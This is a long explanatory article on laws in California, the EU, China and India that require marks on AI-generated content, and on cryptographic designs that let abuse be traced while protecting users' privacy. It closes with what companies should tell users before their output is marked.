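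CalMatters (2026), a Californian news organisation, publishes the text of SB 1000 in its database of bills. As far as is technically feasible, an AI image, video or audio file must contain a hidden disclosure with these details:

- the provider's name
- the AI system's name and version
- the date and time when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier
- whether the system created the content or altered it.

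From 2029, the disclosure must also show whether the system mainly serves as assistive technology for disabled people. The file can contain the details or link to a permanent web page that has them. Either way, the disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. The Act doesn't cover text, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg pointed out in August, and SB 1000 didn't change that.

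The Act doesn't define the unique identifier. The natural reading seems to be a different number for each file. A random number that the provider never links to an account would satisfy that reading, and so would a request identifier that the provider records in a log. The wording doesn't clearly rule out an account number.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* originally barred providers from retaining "personal provenance data" from files that people submitted to their detectors. That term didn't include information inside a digital signature. SB 1000 removed the term, as the June draft had proposed, and the final law instead regulates "personal information", which California's consumer privacy law defines broadly enough to include identifiers that can reasonably be linked to someone.

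The new limits apply mainly to the provider's free detector, which the Act calls a disclosure verification tool. The tool must show any system provenance data it finds, but it may show personal information only if the person concerned has expressly consented to including it in the file. Before that person consents, the provider must warn them that nobody can retract the information from copies already in circulation. The provider also may not keep or share more personal information from submitted files than the Act strictly requires.

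The Act requires a unique identifier in the file, but if that is a request identifier the provider can link to a user through a log, it may count as personal information that the tool must hide. Hiding it in the tool may not achieve much, because the disclosure has to work with recognised industry standards and a reader might find the same number with other software. A provider can avoid the problem by not keeping the link between the number and the user.

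Another clause could limit tracing by restricting the personal information that providers collect. A provider may not make access to its AI system depend on personal information beyond what is "strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". The Act does not require a provider to know who its users are, so the clause, read literally, would stop a company from demanding an email address or phone number before letting someone generate a picture. Microsoft's requirement that people sign in to use Cocreator would be hard to defend on that reading. Legislators may have meant only information that a company collects for marking, but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeats the wording without explaining it.

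The marks the Act requires can also identify people who build AI systems. SB 942 applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users, so the provider was usually a company. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so a student who puts her own small image generator online may now have to include her name in every picture users make with it, unless she can use a business name.

From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users will have to show whether a file has provenance data and let people inspect the system provenance data. They also may not knowingly remove that data or a digital signature, as far as is technically feasible. The Act's definition of a digital signature includes one that identifies a user. So if a photographer has signed a picture with a certificate in her own name, a platform could break the law by removing the signature to protect her.

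Starting in 2028, camera and phone makers must also offer a hidden disclosure in new models that gives the maker's name, the device's name and version number, and the time of the recording. The device must add it by default, but the user can choose not to include it. A serial number isn't required, so a photo can meet the requirement without identifying the individual device that took it, whereas a DocuColor page identifies the individual printer that made it.

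California's attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue violators for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately.

### China's content number and verified accounts

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a compulsory national standard, GB 45438-2025. They require visible labels in many cases and a hidden label in the metadata of AI-generated files. The hidden label must identify the content as AI-generated and include the provider's name or code and a content number. The Measures encourage companies to add watermarks but don't require them.

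The standard's format has one field that shows whether the content is AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or suspected to be. Others contain the producer's name or code and the number it gave the content. The platform that distributes the file adds its own name or code and another number in matching fields. A picture generated in one app and posted in another can therefore contain two numbers, each pointing to a different company's records.

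None of the fields is for the user's name, but Chinese companies usually know who their users are. Since January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis" (the official term for technology that generates or edits realistic content) have required providers to verify users' real identities, for example by phone number or identity card number, and to keep logs as other laws require. Chinese phone numbers are registered to identity documents, so an account with a verified number can be traced to a person.

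Suppose the employee used a Chinese app to draw her cartoon. Her colleagues could read the content number in the file's metadata, but they would learn only which company to ask. If the company had stored the number with her account, officials could get her verified identity from the company. The Measures don't expressly require companies to store this link for every output, so a content number doesn't prove that the link exists.

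In China, a provider may supply content without a visible label if a user requests it, after making the user's responsibilities clear in its user agreement. The provider must then keep logs for at least six months, including information about the recipient, so a user who avoids the visible label leaves a record of having done so.

The Cyberspace Administration of China enforces the Measures together with the authorities for telecommunications, policing and broadcasting. An American operator given a request number might find only a throwaway email address. Real-name registration makes this much less likely in China, even if the marks are identical.

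### India's identifier for the system

India amended its Information Technology Rules in February 2026, effective 20 February. The changes apply to *synthetically generated information*, meaning audio and visual content that shows a person or event in a way people are likely to mistake for real. The definition excludes plain text and probably also obvious cartoons.

A service that lets people make such content must label it prominently and, as far as is technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, including a unique identifier. The rules require the identifier to identify the service's own computer resource that created or changed the content. A number for the AI system would do this without distinguishing between users. The service may not let people remove the label or the metadata.

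This is more precise than California's wording, which doesn't specify what the identifier identifies. But the Indian rules don't forbid a service from using a different number for each request and keeping a log.

They also address identity directly in a separate provision on warnings. A service must tell its users that if they break the law with synthetic content, it may disclose their identity to a complainant who is the victim, in accordance with the law. This provision could help a girl whose classmate has made a fake nude picture of her. It doesn't create a new kind of mark, so the service would have to identify the classmate through its account records.

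An older Indian rule goes further for messages. Since 2021, it has required large messaging services to be able to identify the first person in India to send a message, if a court or an authorised official orders it for certain serious crimes. WhatsApp challenged the rule in court, arguing that to comply it would have to break its encryption and trace everyone's messages. The rule covers AI pictures only when people send them as messages, but it shows that India has been willing to require that content be traceable to a person.

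India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology oversees the rules. The main penalty is that a service that doesn't comply can lose its protection from liability for what its users post.

### Which laws leave the choice to companies

None of the four marking laws requires user-level marks or bans them outright. European companies face the clearest restrictions on adding them, because the GDPR requires companies to justify any number they can link to a person. California mostly restricts what the detector displays. A Chinese company has little need for a user-level mark if it stores content numbers with verified accounts.

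| Law | Must a mark exist? | Required contents | May it identify a user? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 50(2) and the GDPR | Yes, for audio, images, video and text | That AI generated or manipulated the content | Not required; allowed only if it complies with the GDPR | Market surveillance and data protection authorities |
| California: AI Transparency Act | Yes, for images, video and audio | Provider, system and version, time, unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the content | Not required; the provider's detector may show personal information only with consent | Attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels |
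| China: labelling Measures and standard | Yes, in file metadata, with visible labels in many cases | AI status, provider's name or code, content number | Not required; the number can lead to a verified account if the company stores the link | Cyberspace Administration and three other authorities |
| India: amended IT Rules | Yes, for realistic audio and visual content | Visible label, and permanent metadata with an identifier for the service's system | Not required; a victim may obtain a user's identity by a separate legal route | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, and courts when a service loses its protection |

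## Can abuse be traced without making every user identifiable?

The marking laws largely let AI companies decide how traceable their users are. The most private choice is to use the same mark for every user. The alternatives give up some of that privacy so that someone can find an abuser. They differ in who can do the tracing and what stops the tracer from looking up everyone else.

### One key for every account

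A watermark made with one key for all users shows only that the service was involved. This protects users from being identified by outsiders, by anyone who steals the key, or by the operator's own detector. Claude's watermark offers this protection, as Anthropic describes it. In tests by Aremu and colleagues, when accounts shared a key, an outsider could barely tell them apart.

The drawback is that the mark can't help anyone find an abuser. Aremu and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, a compromise in which each group of accounts has its own key. If a service with a million users put 1,000 in each group, a match would narrow the search to 1,000 people. But if only one of them worked at the employee's company, her managers would need little else to identify her.

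### A watermark that only counts

Han and Hashimoto's watermark protects privacy more than a shared key does. It lets someone estimate how much of a large collection of text AI wrote, but reveals very little about any one text, even to a person who holds the key.

They adapted the idea from surveys on sensitive subjects. A researcher who asks people whether they have used illegal drugs can have each person secretly roll a die and lie if it lands on one or two. A "yes" then doesn't prove that the person has used drugs, but the researcher can work out the true share from the total because she knows how often people lie.

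The watermark uses the key to label every possible text green or red, as if by a coin flip. The model writes a draft, and the service delivers it if it is green. If the draft is red, the service delivers it with probability e^−ε and otherwise repeats the process with a new draft. The number ε limits how much one text can reveal. With ε = 1, the service delivers a red draft 37% of the time, so about 73% of delivered texts are green, compared with 50% of texts that people write.

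Suppose an education ministry tests 2,000 essays and finds that 1,185 are green. It would expect about 1,000 if students had written them all and 1,462 if AI had, so it can estimate that AI wrote 40% of them. For any one student, a green result raises the chance of AI use only from 40% to 49%, which is too little to justify an accusation.

In tests on collections of 2,000 web-style texts at this setting, most estimates were within about seven percentage points of the truth. The service needed about 1.5 drafts per answer, so the privacy protection requires roughly 50% more computing. The mark is also fragile because the colour depended on the exact wording of the first 50 tokens, so changing one of those words would give the text a new random colour.

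The guarantee covers each text separately, so someone with the key can still detect AI use across many texts. A manager with the key who checked 100 unedited emails that AI wrote for an employee would expect about 73 green ones instead of 50, a difference too large to be chance. The design is still at the research stage and has been tested only on models with up to eight billion parameters. It would help officials measure AI use, but it can't help a victim identify anyone.

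### Deleting the link after a fixed time

An operator can limit how long abuse is traceable by marking content with a request identifier and later deleting the record that links it to an account. Suppose Microsoft kept a record of which account requested each numbered Paint picture, then deleted it after 30 days. If the employee's cartoon defamed somebody, a court could order Microsoft to look up the account within those 30 days. After that, the number would still be in the picture, but Microsoft could no longer match it to an account.

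Deleting the links after 30 days protects a user from anyone who looks for hers later, and a thief who breaks into the server would find one month of links instead of several years' worth. It doesn't protect her from someone who requests the record on day 29. It also fails if the operator forgets to delete a backup or keeps another log whose times and prompts can restore the link. Deletion can hurt victims because investigations are often slow. The Nashville arrest came nearly eight months after the tip, so a 30-day log would have helped only if someone had asked the company in time to preserve the record.

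A court can also suspend the deletion, as one did in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI. OpenAI had normally deleted user content after 30 days, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In May 2025 the judge ordered the company to preserve this data, and a few days later she refused to narrow the order, according to *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, an account by the law firm Duane Morris. The court ended the duty to save new data that autumn, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved.

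The order didn't apply to business customers whose contracts said that OpenAI would retain nothing. Never recording a link is therefore safer than promising to delete it, although a court might still order a company to start recording. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) argues that a complete record of everything a model wrote would be a straightforward way to establish where a text came from, but that the provider would be liable if private conversations leaked. The paper therefore looks for watermarks that can establish the same facts without the record.

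### Changing the keys

An operator that gives each account its own key can limit the damage by changing the keys regularly. If the employee's account gets a new key every month, an outsider who has learned to recognise her June texts can't use that to find her July ones. Aremu and colleagues point out that this works only if the outsider can't get the list that connects old keys to new ones. Unless the operator deletes that list, changing keys doesn't hide her from the operator or from an authority that obtains the list.

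Old keys also make tracing harder. If a service with a million accounts changed each account's key every month, it would have 24 million keys to try after two years. With the one-layer detector described earlier, keeping the overall false-positive rate at 1% would then take about 940 tokens of text instead of 790. An investigator who knew when someone wrote the text could avoid the problem by trying only that month's keys.

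Changing a key that all users share slightly reduces privacy, because whoever holds the old keys can see which one matches a text and learn the month in which the model wrote it.

### Signing a file without revealing the signer

A photographer who wants to prove she works for Reuters without giving her name has a harder problem, because she needs readers to trust her signature. Paquin compares four ways the photographer could sign her pictures.

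A photographer could make her own certificate and publish it on a website. Readers could then tell that the same person had signed all her pictures, which would suit an artist like Banksy, who wants recognition under a pseudonym. But nobody else vouches for the certificate, so it can't show that she works for an agency. It also links everything she signs, as any reused certificate does.

With *one-use certificates*, an issuer gives a user a new certificate for every picture, so readers can't link her pictures by a repeated serial number or key. Google does this on the Pixel 10, and the phone doesn't need an account to get a certificate, according to *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025). A security chip in the phone creates a new key and proves to Google's server that the phone and camera app are genuine. The server certifies the key, and the phone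 uses it to sign only one image. The phone can also produce its own trusted timestamps, so it doesn't have to contact a timestamp server that might log the request.

Lynch and Hanna write that neither another person nor Google could use the credentials to link a user's images. This protection is much stronger against other people than against Google. Someone who compares two of a user's certificates finds nothing that links them, whatever Google does. But Paquin notes that an issuer can always recognise a certificate it issued, so hiding users from Google depends on its policy of not logging internet addresses and similar details. A company can change such a policy, or a court can order it to. If Google does follow the policy and someone tampers with a phone to sign fakes, Google can't pick out the earlier pictures from that phone.

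*BBS signatures*, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, hide the photographer from the issuer as well. Her agency signs a single credential containing several facts, such as her name, employer and an expiry date. For each picture, her software uses the credential to create a new proof that reveals only the facts she chooses, perhaps just "works for Reuters". *The BBS Signature Scheme* (2026), a draft from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), explains that the proof reveals nothing about the other facts or the agency's original signature. The agency therefore cannot match the proof to her credential.

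Sometimes a newspaper needs to know whether two anonymous pictures came from the same source. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2025) proposes an extension that would let one recipient link a person's proofs over time. The newspaper could build trust in a source without learning her name, and other readers still couldn't connect the pictures.

The fourth method uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The photographer signs with an ordinary certificate, and her software replaces the signature with a proof. Anyone can check that the picture hasn't been altered since it was signed and that it was signed with a valid certificate from a trusted issuer, but the proof hides the certificate's serial number and public key. It can also hide which issuer provided the certificate, by proving only that the issuer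 belongs to a trusted group.

| Method | Can readers link her pictures? | Can the issuer recognise her signature? | Does C2PA support it? | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-made certificate | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes | Anyone can use it now |
| One-use certificates | No | Yes | Yes | Google uses them on the Pixel 10 |
| BBS signatures | No | No | No | Prototype |
| Zero-knowledge proof over an ordinary certificate | No | No | Partly; current software can't check the anonymised record | Prototype for pictures |

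Paquin built the two prototypes himself. He warns against simply adding a BBS credential to an ordinary C2PA record, because the record would still need a standard signature, which readers could use to link records.

Zero-knowledge proofs are more developed in digital identity. Slides presented to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describe Google's Longfellow system, which works with existing credentials, so nobody has to issue new ones. A person can use Longfellow to prove that she is over 18 without giving her birthday. Google Wallet already uses it to let people prove things about themselves to the dating app Bumble. In September 2026, Google donated the software to a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe (Shelat, 2026, *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation*).

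*Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) applies the same idea to locations recorded in C2PA files. In its proof of concept, a photographer can show that she took a picture within a certain distance of a landmark without revealing the exact coordinates. That might be enough to show that she was at a protest while hiding which balcony she stood on.

BBS signatures and zero-knowledge proofs hide a dishonest photographer's identity just as they hide an honest one's. If someone at the agency signs a staged picture, the agency can't find out who signed it.

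### Opening an identity only under conditions

*Group signatures* keep the signer anonymous but give someone the power to identify her. In *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025), an *issuer* admits members and keeps a list of them. Any member can sign on behalf of the group, and readers learn only that some member signed. An *opener* can use a secret to identify the signer, and must prove that it named the right person.

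That proof would have helped anyone framed by a forged mark. In a well-designed scheme, each member also has a secret that never leaves her device, so even the people who run the group can't sign in her name.

A single opener can still unmask anyone it likes. One answer is to split its secret so that, for example, any three of five bodies can open a signature but two can't. The usual method hides the secret on a curve. Take the curve y = 12 + 5x + 2x², where the secret is 12, the height at x = 0. The five bodies receive the heights at x = 1 to 5, which are 19, 30, 45, 64 and 87. The bodies with 19, 30 and 45 can see that the steps between their numbers are 11 and 15, so the step before must be 7, and 19 − 7 = 12. Two bodies can draw endless curves of this kind through their two points, each with a different secret. (Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which two shares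 reveal nothing at all.)

Suppose an image app on a boy's phone adds a group signature to every picture it makes. He uses the app to make a fake nude picture of a classmate and sends her the file. The five bodies are a court office, a data protection authority, a child protection charity, a journalists' union and a university.

1. When the app makes the picture, it encrypts his member number so that only the five bodies can open it. It puts the result in the file with a proof that a genuine member signed this picture.
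2. The girl's lawyer sends the file to all five bodies and asks them to identify the member.
3. Each body checks that the signature belongs to the picture and considers the request. The court office, the authority and the charity agree. The union wants more evidence, and the university doesn't reply.
4. The three that agree each use their share on this one signature and send back a partial result. Together, the results reveal the member number and prove that it is correct.
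5. The app's maker receives a court order, looks up the number on its list and names the account holder.

The bodies should never combine their shares in one place, as happens in the curve example, because whoever saw the whole secret could open every picture the app ever signed. In step 4 they apply their shares separately, so the employee's cartoon stays anonymous even if she uses the same app.

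Because of the split, the girl may have to wait weeks for three decisions, and if three bodies refuse or shut down, nobody can identify the boy.

### Can someone force the bodies to open more?

Bartusek, Garg and colleagues state the main objection in slides for a talk on their own tracing scheme, *End-to-End Secure Messaging with Traceability Only for Illegal Content*. They write that all proposed systems of this kind are open to abuse, and that surveillance and censorship are real threats. A government could order the bodies that can open a signature to do so, or it could start by tracing child abuse content and later add leaks and insults to the president.

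Splitting the secret helps only if the bodies are independent. If each of the five independently had a 10% chance of giving in to improper pressure, three or more would give in about 0.9% of the time. If one government can command all five, the chance is whatever it is for that government. *Abuse Resistant Traceability with Minimal Trust for Encrypted Messaging Systems* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of earlier designs that divided the work among several servers, because one company often runs all of them.

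Bartusek and colleagues answer the objection by building the limit into the encryption. In their messaging scheme, an outside body such as NCMEC approves a list of illegal images, and the service builds that list into the group's public key. When someone sends a picture, the app ties the sender's encrypted identity to it, and the service can use its secret to decrypt that identity only if the picture is on the list. The sender stays anonymous for all other pictures, even if the service is dishonest or under orders. Users' software can check that the key contains an approved list without seeing the images.

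The scheme is fast enough to be practical. Signing and checking take tens of milliseconds, and the signature adds less than 1% to a typical 400-kilobyte image. The scheme's protection depends on the outside body being honest when the service creates the key. Bartusek and colleagues suggest requiring several bodies to approve every item on the list, so that a government would have to control all of them and the service. The government could still order the service to create a new key with a longer list, which would expose people who sign pictures from then on but wouldn't open signatures made with the old key.

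A list fixed in advance is weak against AI abuse because a new picture, like the boy's, can't be on it when he sends it. Wang and colleagues' system instead checks the current list when someone reports a message. It identifies the sender only if enough recipients report the message, a regulator finds it on its list, and a separate moderator reviews it and agrees. Each of these steps removes one layer of the encryption, and the platform removes the last.

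Updating the list lets the system trace new abuse, but it also lets the regulator add a protest leaflet, which the moderator is there to catch. Wang and colleagues prove that the system resists misuse as long as any one of the participants is honest, whether the platform, the regulator, the moderator or the recipients. Requiring many reports is the weakest of these checks by itself, because a dishonest platform can invent users to file them. It also fails some victims, because when a blackmailer sends a picture only to the girl in it, she is the only one who can report it.

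Other designs set the threshold differently. *k-Anonymous Group Signatures* (Banerjee, Bozhko and Rupp, 2025) proposes keeping a person anonymous until others have reported a certain number of different illegal items from her. This would protect someone who is mistakenly reported once, but also someone who does one terrible thing. In the efficient version, computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of signatures, but people can tell when two signatures came from the same member. A version that prevents this needs computation that grows with the square of the number of signatures. For a million signatures and a threshold of five, that means about five trillion steps instead of one million. *Threshold Reporting Protocol for Traceability in Anonymous Social Networks* (Blazy and Mallordy, 2025) proposes that an authority validate each report before it counts, which makes false reports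 less dangerous but gives that authority more power.

### Could an AI service use these schemes?

The schemes by Bartusek, Wang, Banerjee, Blazy and their respective colleagues are all for messaging or social networks, and none of the four papers describes a deployed service. But Wang and colleagues built theirs with techniques that the messaging app Signal already uses, so the cryptography isn't far-fetched. AI outputs raise two further problems.

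One problem is that these signatures are too large to fit in a watermark. A signature in Bartusek and colleagues' scheme is 3.5 kilobytes, or about 28,000 bits, while Microsoft's *InvisMark* hides 256 bits in a picture and the text watermarks described earlier carry 32. Some group signatures need only about 200 bytes, but even that is 1,600 bits. The signature would therefore have to go in the file's metadata, which many social media sites remove, or in an online repository that a short number in the picture points to. If the boy posted a screenshot, the girl's lawyer might have nothing to send to the five bodies.

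The other problem is that the operator may already know which user made the output. In a messaging app, the sender's phone creates the signature and the service doesn't need to see the message. But when someone uses ChatGPT, OpenAI's servers write the text for a known account. If the company logs the output, the police can go to it with a warrant and bypass the five bodies. Group signatures make more sense for an app that generates images on the user's own device, provided that it doesn't also send each prompt to a server with the user's account details. Paint's Cocreator, for example, does send them.

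An online service could admit users anonymously, perhaps with a BBS credential that proves they have a subscription without showing whose it is. Some services already pass prompts to AI companies without identifying the user. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works, using more than 175,000 real prompts. They warn against relying on anonymity alone, because the AI company still reads the prompts and can use their content to work out who wrote them. The employee could use such a service to reach an AI assistant and still reveal her identity by pasting in her notes about the safety records.

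## What should users be told before their output is marked?

The employee could have drawn her cartoon in Paint, found another program or picked up a pencil. To choose sensibly, she needed to know about the hidden number before she typed her description. A notice that would let her judge the risk has to answer nine questions:

1. Does the output contain a mark, and since when?
2. What exactly does the mark contain? "Technical information" could mean a version number or a home address.
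3. Does the mark, or any record the company keeps, lead to an account?
4. Who can read the mark?
5. Who can look up the account behind it?
6. How long does the company keep the link?
7. When does it give the link to the police, a court or anyone else?
8. Does the mark survive copying, screenshots and editing?
9. Can the user turn it off?

The answers matter most in combination. If Microsoft told the employee only that each picture contains a 16-byte number, she probably wouldn't care. She might care if she also learned that a log linking the number to her account lasted a year and that a court could order a search of it. If the log lasted only two days, it might not worry her at all.

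### Three real notices

The table shows which of these questions are answered in the German product sheet for a Xerox DocuColor printer, Microsoft's support pages for Paint and Photos, and Anthropic's two pages about its marks. "Yes" means the company answers the question, whatever the answer is.

| Question | Xerox | Microsoft | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a mark? | Yes | Partly: the content credential, but not the hidden number | Yes |
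| What does it contain? | No | No | Yes for text, in outline for files |
| Does it lead to an account? | Partly: it identifies the printing system | Partly: Microsoft collects user identifiers, but doesn't mention any link to a mark | Partly: the mark doesn't, but the pages don't cover stored chats |
| Who can read it? | No | No | Yes |
| Who can look up the account? | No | No | Yes: nobody can from the mark |
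| How long does the link last? | No | No | The mark has no link; nothing on stored chats |
| When do authorities get it? | No | No | The mark has no link; nothing on stored chats |
| Does it survive copying and editing? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the user turn it off? | No | No | Partly: it applies everywhere, but the pages don't mention a setting |

Twenty years ago, Xerox told German buyers more about its hidden mark than Microsoft now tells Paint users about the one in their images. Microsoft's Paint page mentions the content credential but gives readers no reason to suspect that the pixels also contain a number. CyberInsider calls the number "less clearly disclosed". Office Watch complains that the name "Content Credentials" is accurate but hides what is going on. In an article about its own tools, Microsoft wrote that its credentials disclose the use of AI, the time of creation and "other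 details", a phrase too vague to tell users what else is disclosed.

The table covers only the pages about the marks or the product, so it may miss answers in a company's general privacy policy. On the Photos page, for instance, Microsoft refers users to its privacy statement. But a user can't apply a general retention rule to a number if she doesn't know the number exists.

Anthropic informs users best, partly because its mark contains nothing about the user, so it has no log to describe. The main gap in its disclosure concerns stored chats, which could offer another way to trace the text. A user who reads that the watermark "can't be traced" to a person or a chat could wrongly conclude that the text can't be traced at all.

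The dates are also unclear. Ticong (2026) reported in *Claude Now Leaves Machine-Readable Marks on AI-Generated Content* on 11 August 2026 that the marking system had taken effect on 2 August. Three days later, Anthropic announced that "future Claude models" would watermark their text. Someone who used Claude that week would not have known from these two statements whether her text contained a mark. Anthropic now lists the models that support marking, but not the date on which each older model began. A user who wrote a letter with an older model in September would need that date to know whether the letter might be marked.

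### When and where to tell people

A company can put the information in its terms of service, help pages or settings page, or in a message shown when the user makes or saves something.

Terms of service protect the company well, but they are a poor way to inform users because people accept them once, usually long before they make anything they would want to keep anonymous. Help pages are easier to read, but users have to look for them. PPC Land, a marketing news site, noted that Anthropic's page has a "plain administrative title" and sits in the privacy and legal section of the help centre. Most people who use Claude through another company's writing app won't see that page. Anthropic tells developers to assess their own legal duties, and it is up to those developers whether their customers hear about the watermark.

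A settings page can inform people while they are making a choice. Microsoft 365 users can turn the visible watermark on or off in their online privacy dashboard. Microsoft warns on the page explaining this switch that even with the watermark off, the file's metadata may include the AI model, the app and the time. Paint's users need a similar warning beside their own setting. At work, the person who sees the information may not be the one who decides. Microsoft lets employees control the visible mark on images, but their employer's IT administrator controls marks on video and audio.

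One advantage of telling users when they save is that they have a particular file in mind and are about to do something with it. Microsoft already interrupts people at that point. In June 2026 it began testing a visible watermark in Photos, with the choices Never, Always and Ask Every Time, and a confirmation when the user saves. Paint has the same three choices and limits direct saves of AI images to four formats that can hold a content credential. Li found that answering "No" when Paint asks leaves out only the logo. One more sentence in that dialog would correct the false impression that "No" leaves the picture unmarked.

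But a message at saving comes too late to be the only notice. By then Microsoft's server has issued the number and may have logged it, so a record could exist even if the user discards the picture. She needs the main notice before her first prompt and a short reminder when she saves.

In its design guidance, C2PA recommends that software makers tell creators at the start what the software will record and how others will see it. In the Save or Export dialog, creators should be able to preview the record, hide optional details, change or confirm their identity, and decide how to attach the record to the file. The software should also tell them whether it stores the record in the file, online or both. Automated programs that make files have no such dialog, so C2PA asks their makers to document what the programs sign.

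The guidance doesn't clearly cover request identifiers. C2PA says software must let people opt in before it records personally identifiable information, but a software maker could argue that a random number isn't personal. A preview could show the user the number in the file but not the server log that gives it meaning, so the dialog would have to explain that the company can connect the two.

Adobe's *C2PA metadata in Creative Studio* is a useful model for the layout. A table lists what a user might do, such as generating a picture from a prompt, and shows whether the software attaches metadata in each case, so a designer can find the line about her own task without reading the rest. Under a separate heading on what happens as the content moves, Adobe says the whole record stays with an image when someone downloads it or uses it in an advertisement.

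### Do people notice or understand the information?

The closest evidence comes from experiments with content credentials, and those experiments tested people looking at media, not people making it.

Forstner, Lysova and colleagues, in *Evaluating Image Trust Labels in a News Recommender System*, showed news articles to 202 people in Britain and the United States. One group saw no labels. The others saw either a C2PA label on the pictures or one of two versions of a new "Image Trust Score", modelled on the letter grades that some European countries put on food. Participants could click for an explanation, but very few did. The rates were 4% for the C2PA label and 2% and 6% for the two scores. Each group had only about 50 people, so the differences between labels mean little.

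Of those who had seen a label, 44% chose "How trustworthy the article is" as its meaning, although it described only the picture. The true level of misunderstanding may be higher, because the researchers also accepted "How much of the picture is real/fake" as correct, yet C2PA expressly doesn't vouch for the truth of what a record contains. People who saw the C2PA label often thought they understood it better than they did.

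In a much larger experiment, *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) asked 6,114 people in the United States, Britain and Norway to judge six article previews each, with or without a provenance label. The labels made pictures seem more transparent and credible and increased trust in the news source. This result is more encouraging, but people can trust a label they have misread. In the smaller experiment, every label raised trust in the article, even though none of the labels described the article.

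Credentials can also make people doubt a genuine picture. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) reports an experiment in which 595 social media users rated pictures and videos in an imitation Twitter feed, then rated them again with provenance information added. The information often helped them doubt deceptive content. However, according to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, some participants stopped believing honest content when the provenance information seemed unreliable. Photographers therefore have a reason besides privacy to preview the record before they publish.

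These figures can't predict how many users would read a notice about marks, because someone whose anonymity is at stake may read more carefully than someone browsing the news. But they do suggest that a company shouldn't put the important part of the notice behind a link. Forstner and colleagues drew the same conclusion about labels and recommended a short explanation in the label itself.

### What the GDPR requires a company to tell users

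When a company collects personal data from someone, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to say who it is, why it wants the data, what its legal basis is, who will receive the data, and how long it will keep the data or how it will decide that. The company must also explain the person's rights, including the rights to see the data, ask for its deletion and complain to a regulator. Another article requires all this information to be concise and in plain language.

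The duty covers only personal data, so a company wouldn't have to mention a watermark that contains none. It does apply to an operator that collects a user's prompt and account details and uses them to keep a log of request identifiers. The identifier is slightly harder to classify because the operator creates it rather than collecting it from the user. It may fall under Article 14, a parallel duty for data from other sources, which can allow up to a month to inform the user. A fair operator would not use that delay, since it knows about the identifier before the user does.

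Article 13 requires the operator to answer some of the nine questions. It must say how long it keeps the link and why. If it kept the log to restore lost credentials and later wanted to use it to find people who leak documents, it would have to tell users first. But the article doesn't expressly require it to say whether a mark survives a screenshot, who has a detector or whether marking can be turned off. The list of recipients can even omit the police, because the GDPR's definition of a recipient excludes public authorities that obtain data for a particular inquiry. A notice could therefore comply with Article 13 and still omit the people the employee most needs to know about.

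### Where disclosure is not enough

Companies sometimes treat a clear notice as the end of their responsibility, reasoning that anyone who objects can go elsewhere. One commenter on the Tom's Hardware article welcomed a robust mark on AI images and didn't mind Microsoft checking prompts, but wished the company had been more open about it. A clear notice might have been enough for him, but it would not be enough for everyone.

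Some marks are compulsory. The European Commission's Code reflects a law that obliges providers to mark AI content whether or not the user likes it. Adobe makes credentials optional for most creative work, but not for anything generated on its Firefly website or through Firefly's programming interface. In these cases users can read in a notice what will happen, but they have no say in it. The notice should at least distinguish what the law requires from what the company has added. EU law requires a mark on the employee's cartoon, but it doesn't require a new number for each request. If Microsoft told her that "the law requires this watermark", it would mislead her about who decided to add the number.

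Users also can't easily go elsewhere if every convenient service marks its output, or if their employer has chosen the software. Consent under the GDPR has to be freely given, so an operator shouldn't say users have consented to a compulsory log. If the operator relies instead on its interest in preventing abuse, users have a right to object, and it must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. It could honour an objection by deleting the record that links the number in the picture to the user's account. The number could stay in the picture because it would no longer identify anyone.

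Marking and logging can also affect people who never saw the notice. Suppose a man asks an image service to draw his neighbour, by name, drunk at a school play. The log now contains her name beside his account, though she has never used the service. Article 14 gives people in her position some right to information, with exceptions, including when telling them would take disproportionate effort. The people who receive the picture haven't agreed to anything either, and one of them may upload it to a detector.

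The neighbour needs the operator to collect less data, delete it sooner and restrict who can search it, because better wording in the notice can't protect her. These limits also protect users who skipped the notice, and the experiments with labels suggest that could be most users.

### Does a full notice help people who abuse the service?

An operator might reply that honest answers to all nine questions would show people how to avoid detection. A blackmailer who knows that a picture contains a number will use another program. One who knows that the link lasts 30 days can wait until it expires before sending the picture.

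This objection is partly right, especially about timing. But secrecy has a poor record, since outsiders uncovered both the DocuColor's code and Paint's hidden number. Once such a discovery is public, people with something to hide are the most likely to act on it, while ordinary users remain uninformed. Careless offenders might not read a notice closely, and some who did might be deterred.

An operator can still keep some things to itself. A reasonable test is whether the missing detail would change a careful user's view of who could identify her. By that test, the operator can withhold:

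- the key, and where in the picture or text the program hides each bit
- the score at which its detector reports a match
- the particular edits that destroy the mark
- the patterns of use that lead its staff to investigate an account.

The operator must tell users that the mark exists, that it links to an account and that a court can obtain that link. It can say that the mark "may survive" editing and keep its test results private, but it mustn't let people believe that a screenshot removes a mark that usually survives one. How much to say about the retention period is harder to decide. The operator could give an upper limit, such as "no more than 90 days", and delete most links sooner at times it doesn't announce. An abuser couldn't be sure that his link was gone until the 90 days were over, and a user who planned around the limit would never have her link kept longer than she expected.

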